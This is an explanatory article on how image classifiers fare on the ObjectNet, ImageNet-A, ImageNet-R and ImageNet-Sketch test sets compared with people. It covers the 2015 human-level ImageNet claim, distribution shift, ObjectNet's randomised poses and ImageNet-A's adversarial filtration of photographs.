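# ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: how image classifiers and people compare on unfamiliar pictures

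## ImageNet, the human-level claim and distribution shift

ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are four collections of pictures that researchers published in 2019 and 2020 to test image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. They share object classes with ImageNet, one of the most widely used benchmarks, but show the objects in ways that ImageNet's photographs seldom do. ObjectNet shows household objects in odd poses, ImageNet-A contains photographs that a particular classifier got wrong, and ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain drawings and other artistic depictions. On most of the four, classifiers' accuracy was between 40 and 90 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. In 2015 researchers had reported that a classifier made fewer errors on ImageNet than a person, and the four sets became evidence in a dispute over what that result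 had shown.

### The ImageNet task

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, sorted under nouns from the lexical database WordNet. For an annual competition that began in 2010, the organisers cut it down to 1,000 classes, and researchers usually mean this smaller version when they say "ImageNet". In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues give its size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, each with a single correct label. The classes include "strawberry", "restaurant" and some 120 breeds of dog. An ImageNet classifier is a model trained on those training images to assign one of the 1,000 classes to a new image.

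For each image, the classifier computes a score for every class. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of images whose correct label has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the percentage whose correct label is among the five highest. The competition ranked entrants by top-5 error (100% minus top-5 accuracy) because annotators had recorded only one object per image. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, the image doesn't determine which label counts as correct, and a classifier that scores "apple" highest is marked wrong under top-1 accuracy. Allowing five answers avoids most of these errors.

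Top-1 scoring is too strict when an image has more than one correct label. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) found that this was true of 18.2% of the validation images they reviewed. One image labelled "picket fence" shows a gown in front of a fence, and top-1 scoring counts "gown" as an error. Top-5 scoring can be too lenient. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a classifier that cannot tell them apart can list all five and be marked correct. The researchers also measured multi-label accuracy, which accepts any correct label. The typical model's multi-label accuracy was about 9 points above its top-1 accuracy and about 7 below its top-5 accuracy.

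According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported figure for ImageNet. They relabelled the whole validation set, judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found objects from several classes in a third of the images. The competition's organisers had found only five wrong labels when they checked 1,500 test images.

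More important for the comparison with people, the benchmark's training and test images were collected in the same way. The organisers took the training images from ImageNet, gathered more by the same procedure, and divided the new ones at random into validation and test sets. The procedure was to query search engines for each class name, in several languages, and pay online workers to confirm that the object was present. Any bias introduced by the photographers, search engines or workers therefore affects the training and test images alike. For instance, cows tend to stand on green pasture, so a classifier that has learned to answer "cow" when it detects pasture will score well on both. The resemblance is deliberate, because accuracy on a held-out test set estimates accuracy on future images from the same source, but that estimate may not hold for images from a different source.

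### The 2015 claim

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) combined six neural networks and reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set. Human error had been estimated at 5.1%, and they described their result as the first, to their knowledge, to surpass human-level performance on the task.

The human error rate of 5.1% came from one annotator, whom Russakovsky and colleagues trained on 500 images. The annotator then labelled 1,500 test images through an interface that listed all 1,000 classes with 13 example photographs each. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%. Even if one accepts the better annotator as the standard, a sample of 1,500 gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way, several times the 0.16-point difference on which the human-level claim rested.

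About 37% of the annotator's errors involved fine distinctions between similar species or breeds, and another 24% occurred because the annotator did not think of the right class. On the same images, GoogLeNet, the winning model of 2014, made roughly a fifth of its errors on small or thin objects, 13% on pictures with photographic filters, and about 6% on abstract depictions such as paintings, sketches, plush toys and statues. The annotator made no errors on abstract depictions. These differences hinted, years before ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, that a person and a model with similar total error could have different abilities.

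He and colleagues wrote that their result did not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general, and that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects in cases trivial for people. The competition's winning error fell further, to 3.57% later in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

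Shankar and colleagues later repeated the comparison more carefully. Five people, all co-authors, trained on validation images outside the evaluation sample and wrote a guide to the confusing classes. They then labelled 2,000 images, with 100 example photographs per class to consult. On the half that came from ImageNet, their multi-label accuracy ranged from 91.9% to 97.3%. All five beat the models of early 2015, by between 3 and 9 points. Only the newest models, from 2020, came close to the best human. The best model scored 95.5%, and a paired statistical test favoured the best human (p = 0.037). The gap was wider on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where the best human exceeded 99% and the best model reached 95%.

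Three of the five had reviewed these images months earlier, when compiling the correct labels, but the other two had not, and both outscored the best model. A stronger reason for caution is that five motivated experts with a reference guide do not represent people in general. Their results show what human vision can do at this task after long preparation. That is the relevant comparison for a model trained on more than a million labelled examples.

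### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. Even a small shift can matter. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could, including the photo-sharing site, the upload period and the instructions to workers. Across a wide range of models, top-1 accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, ImageNetV2, than on the original. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

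They separated the possible causes by writing the drop as a sum:

accuracy drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the accuracy that models owe to years of tuning against the same test images. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old images and the new. Sampling error is the luck of the draw, and with 10,000 new images it amounts to about 1 point, far too little to explain the result. If tuning were to blame, the later and more heavily tuned models should have lost the most. In fact the ranking of models hardly changed, and the new scores followed a straight line (in percentages):

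new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Because the slope is above 1, better models lost slightly less accuracy. That left the distribution gap as the most likely cause of the drop, meaning the new images were probably slightly harder than the originals.

The size of the real drop is debatable. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, cite a reanalysis by Engstrom and colleagues that puts it below 3.6 points. Still, in the study by Shankar and colleagues, each of the five human labellers scored within 1 point of their original-set accuracy on the new images, while every model tested lost 5 to 8 points even under multi-label scoring.

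ImageNetV2 is an example of a natural distribution shift, which researchers create by collecting different real images. They create a synthetic shift by running existing images through a program. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift synthetic if someone has modified the images to test robustness, and natural if not. Synthetic shifts include random noise, blur, simulated fog, heavy JPEG compression and adversarial examples, in which an algorithm adjusts the pixels to cause an error. Natural shifts can include pictures that people staged or selected for a test. Photographers posed the objects in ObjectNet as instructed, and ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a classifier got wrong, but both count as natural because the photographs themselves are unmodified.

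Across 204 models, Taori and colleagues found almost no connection between resistance to synthetic shifts and resistance to natural ones, so synthetic shifts are a poor substitute in testing, though they are easy to produce and define. They measured how far each model's accuracy under a shift exceeded what its ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted. The excess on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, had a correlation of 0.24 with the excess on corrupted images and −0.05 with the excess on adversarial examples.

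Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disagreed with the more general reading of this result. In their experiments, training on artificially distorted images cut a classifier's error on ImageNet-R by more than 10 points, and performance on synthetic blur tracked performance on real blurry photographs. They argued that such training helps when a shift changes texture and local image statistics, but does little when it changes something else, such as the country where the photographs were taken. On that view, a synthetic test can stand in for some natural shifts, but researchers can't assume in advance which ones.

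### Comparing scores across test sets

Three of the four test sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes. ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's, and ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 each. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) designed the fourth, ImageNet-Sketch, to match the full list in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. A fair comparison on a subset can require adjustments.

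Researchers can make two adjustments when a test set covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Because some classes are easier than others, they measure baseline accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. They may also discard a model's scores for the other 800 classes before picking the highest. Suppose that for a painting of a hen, the top score goes to a class outside the 200 and the next highest to "hen". Discarding the outside classes turns a wrong answer into a right one. This restriction can raise accuracy but never lower it, so it has to apply to both sets of images for the difference between them to be meaningful. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) applies it to both ImageNet-R and the matching 200 classes of ImageNet.

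The resulting loss can be expressed in two ways, and the literature does not always make clear which it is using. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, serves as an example, with the error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report in *The Many Faces of Robustness*:

| | Ordinary ImageNet images, 200 classes | ImageNet-R, same 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 92.1% | 36.1% |

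Accuracy falls from 92.1% to 36.1%, a drop of 56.0 percentage points, or about 61% of the starting accuracy. The drop would appear to be only 40 points if the baseline were the model's accuracy on all 1,000 classes, about 76%. Relative figures can also make small differences look large. The 2015 result was a "26% relative improvement" over GoogLeNet, with error falling from 6.66% to 4.94%.

### The argument from the four test sets

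Assembled from the papers behind the test sets, the case against the human-level claim has four premises:

1. A system that recognises objects as people do should succeed wherever people do.
2. People recognise the objects in these images.
3. The classifiers do not.
4. The classifiers' failures are failures of recognition, and not effects of framing, labelling or image selection.

It follows that high accuracy on ImageNet did not show human-level recognition.

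Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, compare image benchmarks with scientific experiments. Experimenters add controls so that a subject cannot succeed by exploiting a trivial correlation, but image benchmarks had mostly lacked them. If training and test photographs share the same biases, a classifier can exploit those biases without anyone noticing. *ObjectNet* also notes that people move easily to new collections of images. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, write that some call ImageNet classifiers "superhuman", but that their performance is "decidedly subhuman" once the test images stop resembling the training images. For renditions, *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites evidence that people recognise scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

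The conclusion concerns only what a benchmark score is evidence for, and He and colleagues conceded much of it in 2015. It does not imply that classifiers must always fail on such images. If a later model succeeded on all four sets, the third premise would be false of that model, but the 2015 ImageNet scores would be no better as evidence.

Each premise can be disputed. People have seen drawings and toys all their lives, whereas ImageNet's collectors told their annotators to accept "photos only", so it is debatable whether a model trained only on ImageNet should be expected to do as well. The human accuracy figures for the four sets are partly rough estimates, such as the figure of about 90% that ImageNet-A's makers gave for their own graduate students. The classifiers that failed date from 2019 and 2020. Some of the failures may also be due to faulty labels in the tests. Volkov and colleagues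 report that ImageNet's labelling problems carry over into the test sets derived from it, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop on ObjectNet remained after another researcher, Ali Borji, had allowed for possible label errors there.

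## ObjectNet: household objects in random poses, rooms and viewpoints

ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of household objects. Barbu and colleagues, a team from MIT and IBM, commissioned the photographs, whereas the other three test sets use existing pictures. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and assigned the room, pose and camera angle at random. According to *Object-recognition dataset stumps the world's best vision models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where most of the team worked, the design took three years and the collection took another year.

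### Experimental controls

In an experiment, a control rules out explanations for the result other than the factor under study. In a drug trial, for example, a placebo group shows how many patients would have recovered without the drug. With an image classifier, the factor under study is its ability to recognise the object, but it may instead rely on the object's usual setting, such as pasture for cows. Household objects also have usual settings and poses. In photographs that people share online, plates are mostly in kitchens and chairs stand on their legs.

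The control in ObjectNet is randomisation. If software decides by lot whether a worker photographs a plate in the kitchen or the bedroom, the room carries no information about the class. Barbu and colleagues randomised three properties:

- the room: kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom
- the viewpoint: from above, at 45 degrees or from the side
- the object's rotation: one of 50, spread evenly over a sphere

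ObjectNet's rooms, viewpoints and rotations make 600 possible combinations. The team stored the assigned combination with each photograph, so researchers can compare a classifier's accuracy by room, viewpoint or rotation.

### How the workers took the photographs

The team began with a list of 420 common household objects. They removed 55 that were hard to move (beds), posed a safety risk (fire alarms), confused the workers or raised privacy concerns. They removed another 52, such as golf clubs, because too few homes had them. This left 313 classes.

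The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and received their instructions through an app on their phones. The app offered ten objects, each described in a few words, and the worker picked one they owned or asked for ten more. Except for rough sketches of a fork and a spoon, the app showed no pictures of the objects, because pictures might have led workers to choose objects that looked like them.

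The pose was harder to communicate. The app displayed a rectangular prism with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. The prism started in the object's normal orientation and rotated to the assigned one, and a second animation showed where to hold the camera. The worker carried the object to the assigned room and lined it up with the prism, which stayed over the camera image. Workers matched the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees. Each photograph took about a minute and a half, and pay averaged $10 an hour.

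The 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and the team discarded almost half. In 23% of the submissions, the worker did not have the object and had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Premises where many workers shared the same rooms accounted for 20%, and 10% had the wrong background, a face or other private information. Some photographs had more than one of these problems. The team told its reviewers to reject a photograph only if it clearly broke the instructions, because a stricter rule would have favoured objects that are easy for people to recognise. As a result, some unrecognisable or wrongly labelled pictures probably remain.

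Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that the randomisation is incomplete. Some objects are hard to balance on one corner, so workers held them or settled for an easier pose, which made the true rotations less uniform than the assigned ones. Discarding half of the photographs also left the conditions less balanced. The controls cover only three properties. Certain classes still tend to have certain colours, and every object is one that a person can pick up indoors.

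### Matching ObjectNet's classes to ImageNet's

An ImageNet classifier can be right only on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, counted 18,574 photographs in these classes, with 55 to 284 per class and an average of 164.

A mapping file in Borji's code repository, *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* (2020), gives the ImageNet equivalents for each of the 113 classes. Nine classes have more than one equivalent, and any of these counts as correct. For instance, ObjectNet's "helmet" covers ImageNet's "football helmet" and "crash helmet", and its "chair" covers "barber chair", "folding chair" and "rocking chair". An ordinary kitchen chair is none of these three, so the classifier has no exactly right label for a photograph of one.

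Other matches are loose. "Winter glove" corresponds to "mitten", "pop can" to "pop bottle", and "French press" to "espresso maker". ImageNet's "coffeepot" is arguably a better name for a French press, but a classifier that chooses it gets no credit. These mismatches lower the scores for reasons unrelated to pose or background, though they affect a minority of the classes.

### The ban on training and the red border

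ObjectNet has no training images. Barbu and colleagues release it under a licence that forbids using its photographs to adjust the parameters of any model. If researchers could train on part of ObjectNet, their models could learn whatever biases remain in it, as happens with ImageNet.

ObjectNet's makers also worried that classifiers would be trained on the test images by accident, because researchers gather large image collections automatically from the web. A popular set of bird photographs had already turned out to overlap with ImageNet. The team therefore put a thin red border around every photograph, and the licence requires anyone who posts one online to keep the border. A person who finds such an image in a training collection can then tell that it belongs to a test set, but the border does not stop a program from collecting it. Testers have to crop the border off before running a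 classifier. It is two pixels wide in the original files, but the accompanying description gives the width as one pixel, so a tester who follows the description leaves a red line around every picture.

### The 2019 scores

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, each among the best of its time: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). On the 113 shared classes, both top-1 and top-5 accuracy were 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet was 29%, which implies roughly 70% on the same classes in ImageNet. MIT CSAIL describes a fall from 97% to between 50% and 55%. Those must be top-5 figures, because no classifier of the time came close to 97% on the first guess.

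Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also had higher accuracy on ObjectNet, but the gap between the two scores stayed about the same from 2012 to 2018. Later models, trained on far larger datasets, score much higher on ObjectNet. In a preliminary test, people had an accuracy of around 95%, far better than the 2012 to 2018 models.

Accuracy varied widely between classes. ResNet-152 recognised between 60% and 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% of the French presses, pitchers and plates. The low score for French presses is weak evidence of failed recognition because of the class they have to match. The low score for plates is better evidence, because ImageNet has a class with exactly that name.

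### Retraining the last layer

Accuracy can drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet because of mundane differences between the collections. ObjectNet's photographs come from phone cameras in dim rooms, and many show products that are uncommon in ImageNet. If such differences were the main problem, a small amount of training on ObjectNet photographs should fix it. To test this, Barbu and colleagues made a one-time exception to their ban on training with ObjectNet.

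They used ResNet-152 and retrained only its last layer. The earlier layers of such a network convert an image into a long list of numbers, called features, and the last layer weighs these features to produce a score for each class. Retraining the last layer leaves the features as they are and changes only the weights. The resulting top-1 accuracies were:

| ObjectNet images per class used for retraining | Classes shared with ImageNet | All 313 classes |
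|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Training on eight ObjectNet images per class raised accuracy by 10 points. For comparison, the ObjectNet researchers cited a survey by Kornblith and colleagues of 11 other image collections, in which training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. They concluded that the difficulty lies in the controls rather than the particular look of the photographs.

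The comparison with the survey is less direct than it seems. The survey's baseline appears to have been a model given a single image of each new class, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. ResNet-152 had already been trained on about a thousand ImageNet photographs of each shared class. The overall gain is also sizeable, since 21 points is about half of the original gap. Part of the gain presumably reflects the loose class matches, because a model retrained on ObjectNet's labels learns which objects ObjectNet labels "French press".

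The experiment shows that the features ResNet-152 learned from ImageNet were not good enough to identify these objects reliably, no matter how the last layer weighted them. It does not show why, because unusual poses, clutter or poor lighting would each produce this result. Barbu and colleagues did not try retraining the whole network.

### Whether the controls explain the drop

Each ObjectNet photograph is stored with a record of its background, rotation and viewpoint. Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across these conditions and found that the best and worst differed by about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They wrote that these effects together account for much of the difference in accuracy from ImageNet, and that choosing only the better conditions mostly restores the accuracy seen on other datasets.

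To calculate the gaps, the researchers ranked the conditions by accuracy within each class, then averaged each rank across classes. The "best room" in the average is therefore the kitchen for some classes and the bedroom for others. This makes sense because an unusual room for a plate may be a normal one for a pillow. But the method can produce a gap even if the room makes no difference, because accuracy also varies by chance. Similarly, if four people each toss a coin 41 times, their highest and lowest totals of heads will usually differ, even though no skill is involved.

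Barbu and colleagues do not report how large a gap chance alone would produce, but their figures allow an estimate. The following calculation is made here and does not come from the ObjectNet paper. An average class has 164 photographs, or about 41 per room. Suppose that the room has no effect and that the classifier is right 29% of the time in each. The standard error of the accuracy measured in one room is then

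√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points.

For four independent measurements, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 2.06 standard errors, or 14.6 points here. The true figure should be a little lower, because accuracy varies between classes and chance variation is smaller in classes where the classifier is nearly always wrong. If the class accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected gap is about 13 points. Sampling noise alone would therefore produce a gap of roughly 13 to 15 points between rooms, and the reported gap was 15.

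The same calculation gives a different answer for viewpoint. With three viewpoints there are about 55 photographs in each, and the expected gap from chance is only 9 to 10 points. Real differences and noise add up approximately as squares:

(observed gap)² ≈ (real gap)² + (gap from noise)²

On this basis, the real gap would be about 11 or 12 points for viewpoint and between 3 and 7 for rooms. These figures are rough because the published gaps are rounded, but they suggest that viewpoint had a sizeable effect on accuracy and give only weak evidence that the room did.

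The calculation does not work for rotation. With fifty rotations, each class has about three photographs per rotation, so chance would produce a best-to-worst gap of well over 50 points. The reported 20 points must therefore come from some coarser comparison, which Barbu and colleagues do not describe. They do caution that some rotations are missing for some classes.

The claim that choosing the better conditions restores most of the accuracy has the same weakness, because it rests on the same results used to choose the conditions. Moving from an average condition to the best one also gains only about half of the distance between worst and best. Even if the three gaps are taken at face value and added together, choosing the best condition for each would recover about 25 of the missing 40 to 45 points. It would be sounder to choose the better conditions using half of the photographs and measure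 accuracy on the other half.

The drop of 40 to 45 points is measured between ImageNet and ObjectNet, which differ in more than pose, room and viewpoint. MIT CSAIL notes that many of ObjectNet's photographs come from outside the United States, where ripe oranges may be green and clothing has different shapes and textures. Borji found that cropping the photographs to the object raised accuracy considerably. Isolating the effect of the controls would require a comparison set in which the same workers photographed the same objects in their usual places and positions. No such set exists, so ObjectNet alone cannot show how much of the drop is due to pose.

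### Evidence that isolates pose

A test with computer-generated images comes much closer to isolating the effect of pose. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) took 3D models of 17 objects that belong to ImageNet classes, including an airliner, a cannon, a park bench and a folding chair. They started with each object upright and rotated it around one of three axes, making an image about every two degrees. They did this against two photographs of the object's usual surroundings and one plain grey background, which produced 27,540 images in total. Since the object and the backgrounds stay the same, any difference in accuracy between upright and rotated images must come from the pose.

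All 38 networks tested were less accurate when an object was more than 10 degrees from upright. The drop ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and averaged 29.5. If the drop were similar for household photographs, pose alone could account for most of the accuracy gap on ObjectNet.

It probably does not carry over in full. Abbas and Deny chose only objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when upright. This ensured that the 3D models were recognisable, but a classifier that starts above 90% can lose more points than one that starts at 70%. Some of the turned images also contain too little information for anyone to identify the object. A jeep seen from below could be any sort of car, and the hammerhead shark's head is out of sight from some angles. Abbas and Deny had no human scores for these images, so they could not separate impossible images from those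 that a person would get right. But many of the errors were clearly on images that a person would get right. For example, the best network took a tank for a shield, a cannon for a harp and a chair for a plough.

Abbas and Deny also checked their result on real objects, using about 10,000 frames from ten ImageNet classes in CO3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday things. Accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet test set, and four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. The drop was probably small because a person who walks around a chair films it from many sides while the chair stays upright. Seeing an upright object from the side or back seems to lower accuracy only a little, and tipping the object over seems to lower it much more. CO3D had too few tipped objects to confirm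 this with real photographs.

Abbas and Deny obtained other results that help in interpreting ObjectNet. Turning an object within the plane of the image, like a picture hanging crooked, reduced accuracy almost as much as turning it to reveal another side. Accuracy was lowest at around 90 degrees. Networks trained with rotated images coped well when the whole image was turned, but less well when only the object was. Rotated copies of photographs are easy to add to a training set, but they don't show other sides of an object, such as the underside of a chair.

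Second, pose and background interact. The weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright while the object turned, apparently because they used the background to help identify the object. The best networks did better if the background turned with the object, and only they gained accuracy when the researchers removed upright natural backgrounds, such as a street behind an overturned vehicle. The loss of accuracy therefore cannot be split into a fixed number of points for background and another for pose, although the three separate gaps for ObjectNet might suggest that it can.

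Third, losses from several changes multiply. When Abbas and Deny varied both the rotation and the size of the object, they found that for most networks

P(correct when turned and resized) ≈ P(correct when turned) × P(correct when resized)

A network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 90% on resized ones would be right about 72% of the time on objects that are both. ObjectNet changes the room, viewpoint and rotation together. If each change cut a classifier's accuracy by a quarter, it would fall from 70% to about 30%, close to what happened to ResNet-152. These numbers were chosen to fit, but they show how accuracy can drop by 40 points even if no single change has a severe effect.

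The amount of training data made the largest difference between networks. A version of EfficientNet had the smallest loss, 14.5 points. It was trained with a method called Noisy Student, in which one network labels a large collection of images (300 million in this case) and another learns from them. Network size mattered too, since a smaller network trained by the same method on the same images did no better than networks trained on much less data. A model trained on 3.6 billion images did not do better than the EfficientNet version, possibly because its training had not included rotated copies. ObjectNet's makers had expected that more data would bring diminishing returns and that progress would require new architectures, but these results already conflicted with that view.

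### Tests of pose from 2025 and 2026

The closest successor to this work is *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2025), which found that people excelled at the task while most of the models tested, apart from Google's Gemini, were still brittle. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) describes a smaller experiment with real objects. Researchers rotated a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, to score how well each image matched written descriptions. Unusual positions such as upside-down lowered the scores. The experiment used only three toys and a small version of a model from 2021, so it illustrates the effect but provides little evidence about current systems.

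Most recent tests instead measure whether a model can tell how something is turned. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed 350 photographs to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Each photograph appeared upright, upside down and turned onto each side. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised nearly all the upright photographs, and the stronger ones recognised most of the upside-down ones. None could reliably tell a quarter turn left from a quarter turn right.

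People were right more than 97% of the time on a subset of 50 photographs. The researchers had already discarded any photograph that at least two of the three human judges got wrong, which inflates the human score, though hardly enough to explain the difference between people and models. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) includes a harder version of the task, in which a model is given two pairs of images and must pick the pair where the object has turned further. All four images show the same object, so recognising it doesn't help. A model could name a chair correctly in every position and still be unable to identify which way it had fallen, so failures on such tests are not evidence of failures on ObjectNet.

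Other work tests whether a model treats an object as the same from different sides. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), models became less accurate at picking out objects in indoor scenes as the camera moved away from the positions in the reference images. Some models, including DINOv3 and CLIP, lost much less accuracy than others at extreme angles.

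*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared models with more than 300 people at finding the one object that did not match the others when the objects were shown from different viewpoints. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, DINOv2-Large, a widely used model trained on single images, scored 0.285, far below the human level. VGGT, which uses DINOv2-Large as its first stage but also learned from multiple views of the same scenes, matched human accuracy.

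The task involves matching shapes, not naming them, so the result does not directly predict a score on ObjectNet. It does bear on an explanation given in 2019 by Dan Gutfreund of the ObjectNet team, who said that the classifiers' architecture lacked the notion of objects as three-dimensional things that can turn and move. The 2026 result suggests that a model can learn much of this from its training images if they show the same things from more than one side.

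## ImageNet-A: photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong

ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, contains 7,500 photographs that a classifier failed to recognise. Unlike ObjectNet's makers, who commissioned their pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded a large number of existing photographs. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them, discarded those that either version recognised, and tested other networks on the rest. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes, but most of the networks tested scored below 10% on ImageNet-A. This drop is larger than on any of the other three test sets, but it is harder to interpret because the selection guarantees a low score for at least one model.

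### Adversarial filtration

Adversarial filtration means building a test set by keeping only the examples that a chosen model gets wrong. Researchers first used a milder form of it for language models, to remove questions that a model can answer from a superficial cue. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), for example, measured how badly two small language models did on each candidate question and put the hardest questions in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues say they were the first to collect images this way. Language researchers usually remove only the easiest examples, whereas ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest.

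The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered. They are adversarial only in the broad sense that someone picked them to make a model fail. The title *Natural Adversarial Examples* can mislead, because most adversarial examples are made by an algorithm that adjusts an image's pixels.

Earlier research had found that most altered images made to fool one model fool only models of a similar design, but ImageNet-A's photographs fooled every type of network that its makers tried. Training on altered images, the standard defence against them, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.17% to 1.68%.

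### Selecting the photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a gross error, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than an understandable one, such as mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided classes that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral") and classes that often form the backdrop of a picture ("valley"). They also avoided combinations of classes that tend to appear in the same photograph, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

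The photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site where people post and identify pictures of wildlife. Users' tags served as provisional labels. ImageNet's test set would have been too small to use as the source, because the filter would have left no images in some classes.

The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks, both trained on ImageNet. One received further training on the 200 classes. For the other, the researchers simply ignored its scores for the remaining 800 classes. The selection then had four steps:

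1. Each network classified ten crops of the photograph. If either network was right about any crop, the researchers discarded the photograph.
2. They also discarded it if either network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion. Without this limit, a few common confusions, such as the one between Persian cats and lynxes, would have filled much of the set.
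4. Graduate students, who had memorised the classes, went through the remaining photographs and picked those that were clear, correctly labelled and free of objects from other classes. This took several months.

For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students picked 80, about one in a thousand of the photographs downloaded, although they could have found hundreds more with more time. The networks' accuracy cannot be inferred from the 89% of photographs they filtered out, because a photograph was removed if either network classified any of its ten crops correctly.

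The 15% limit in ImageNet-A's selection procedure applies only to the correct class. No step requires a network to be confident in its wrong answer, so a photograph could qualify even if the network spread its confidence thinly over a dozen wrong classes. Later descriptions sometimes call the photographs "confidently" misclassified, which the procedure does not guarantee.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how much ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance. This compares two collections of images by the features that a neural network extracts from them, and identical collections have a distance of 0. The distance between ImageNet's validation and test images is about 1, while the distance between ImageNet-A and either of them is about 50. Some of this difference is expected, since the researchers used one neural network's responses to select the photographs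 and another's features to measure the distance.

### What a score on a filtered set can mean

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard ResNet-50 scores 0.00% on ImageNet-A. This is because the photographs were selected from ones ResNet-50 got wrong, so the score is no evidence that it is a poor classifier. Even a model that erred on one photograph in 10,000 would score zero on a set made from its own errors, if the researchers downloaded enough photographs to fill the set.

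For the same reason, a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-A measures how far it shares the errors of the networks in the filter. An accuracy of 2% does not mean that the classifier would get 98% of difficult photographs wrong, let alone 98% of ordinary ones.

Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, are each 90% accurate on a pool of 10,000 photographs, so each gets 1,000 wrong. The researchers keep only the 1,000 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on them, while B's score depends on how many of its own errors are among them:

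| Errors of A and B | Photographs both get wrong | B's accuracy on A's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 90% |
| Half shared | 500 | 50% |
| Identical | 1,000 | 0% |

B is equally good in all three cases, but its score on the filtered set ranges from 0% to 90%. If classifiers made their errors independently, ImageNet-A would have been difficult only for ResNet-50.

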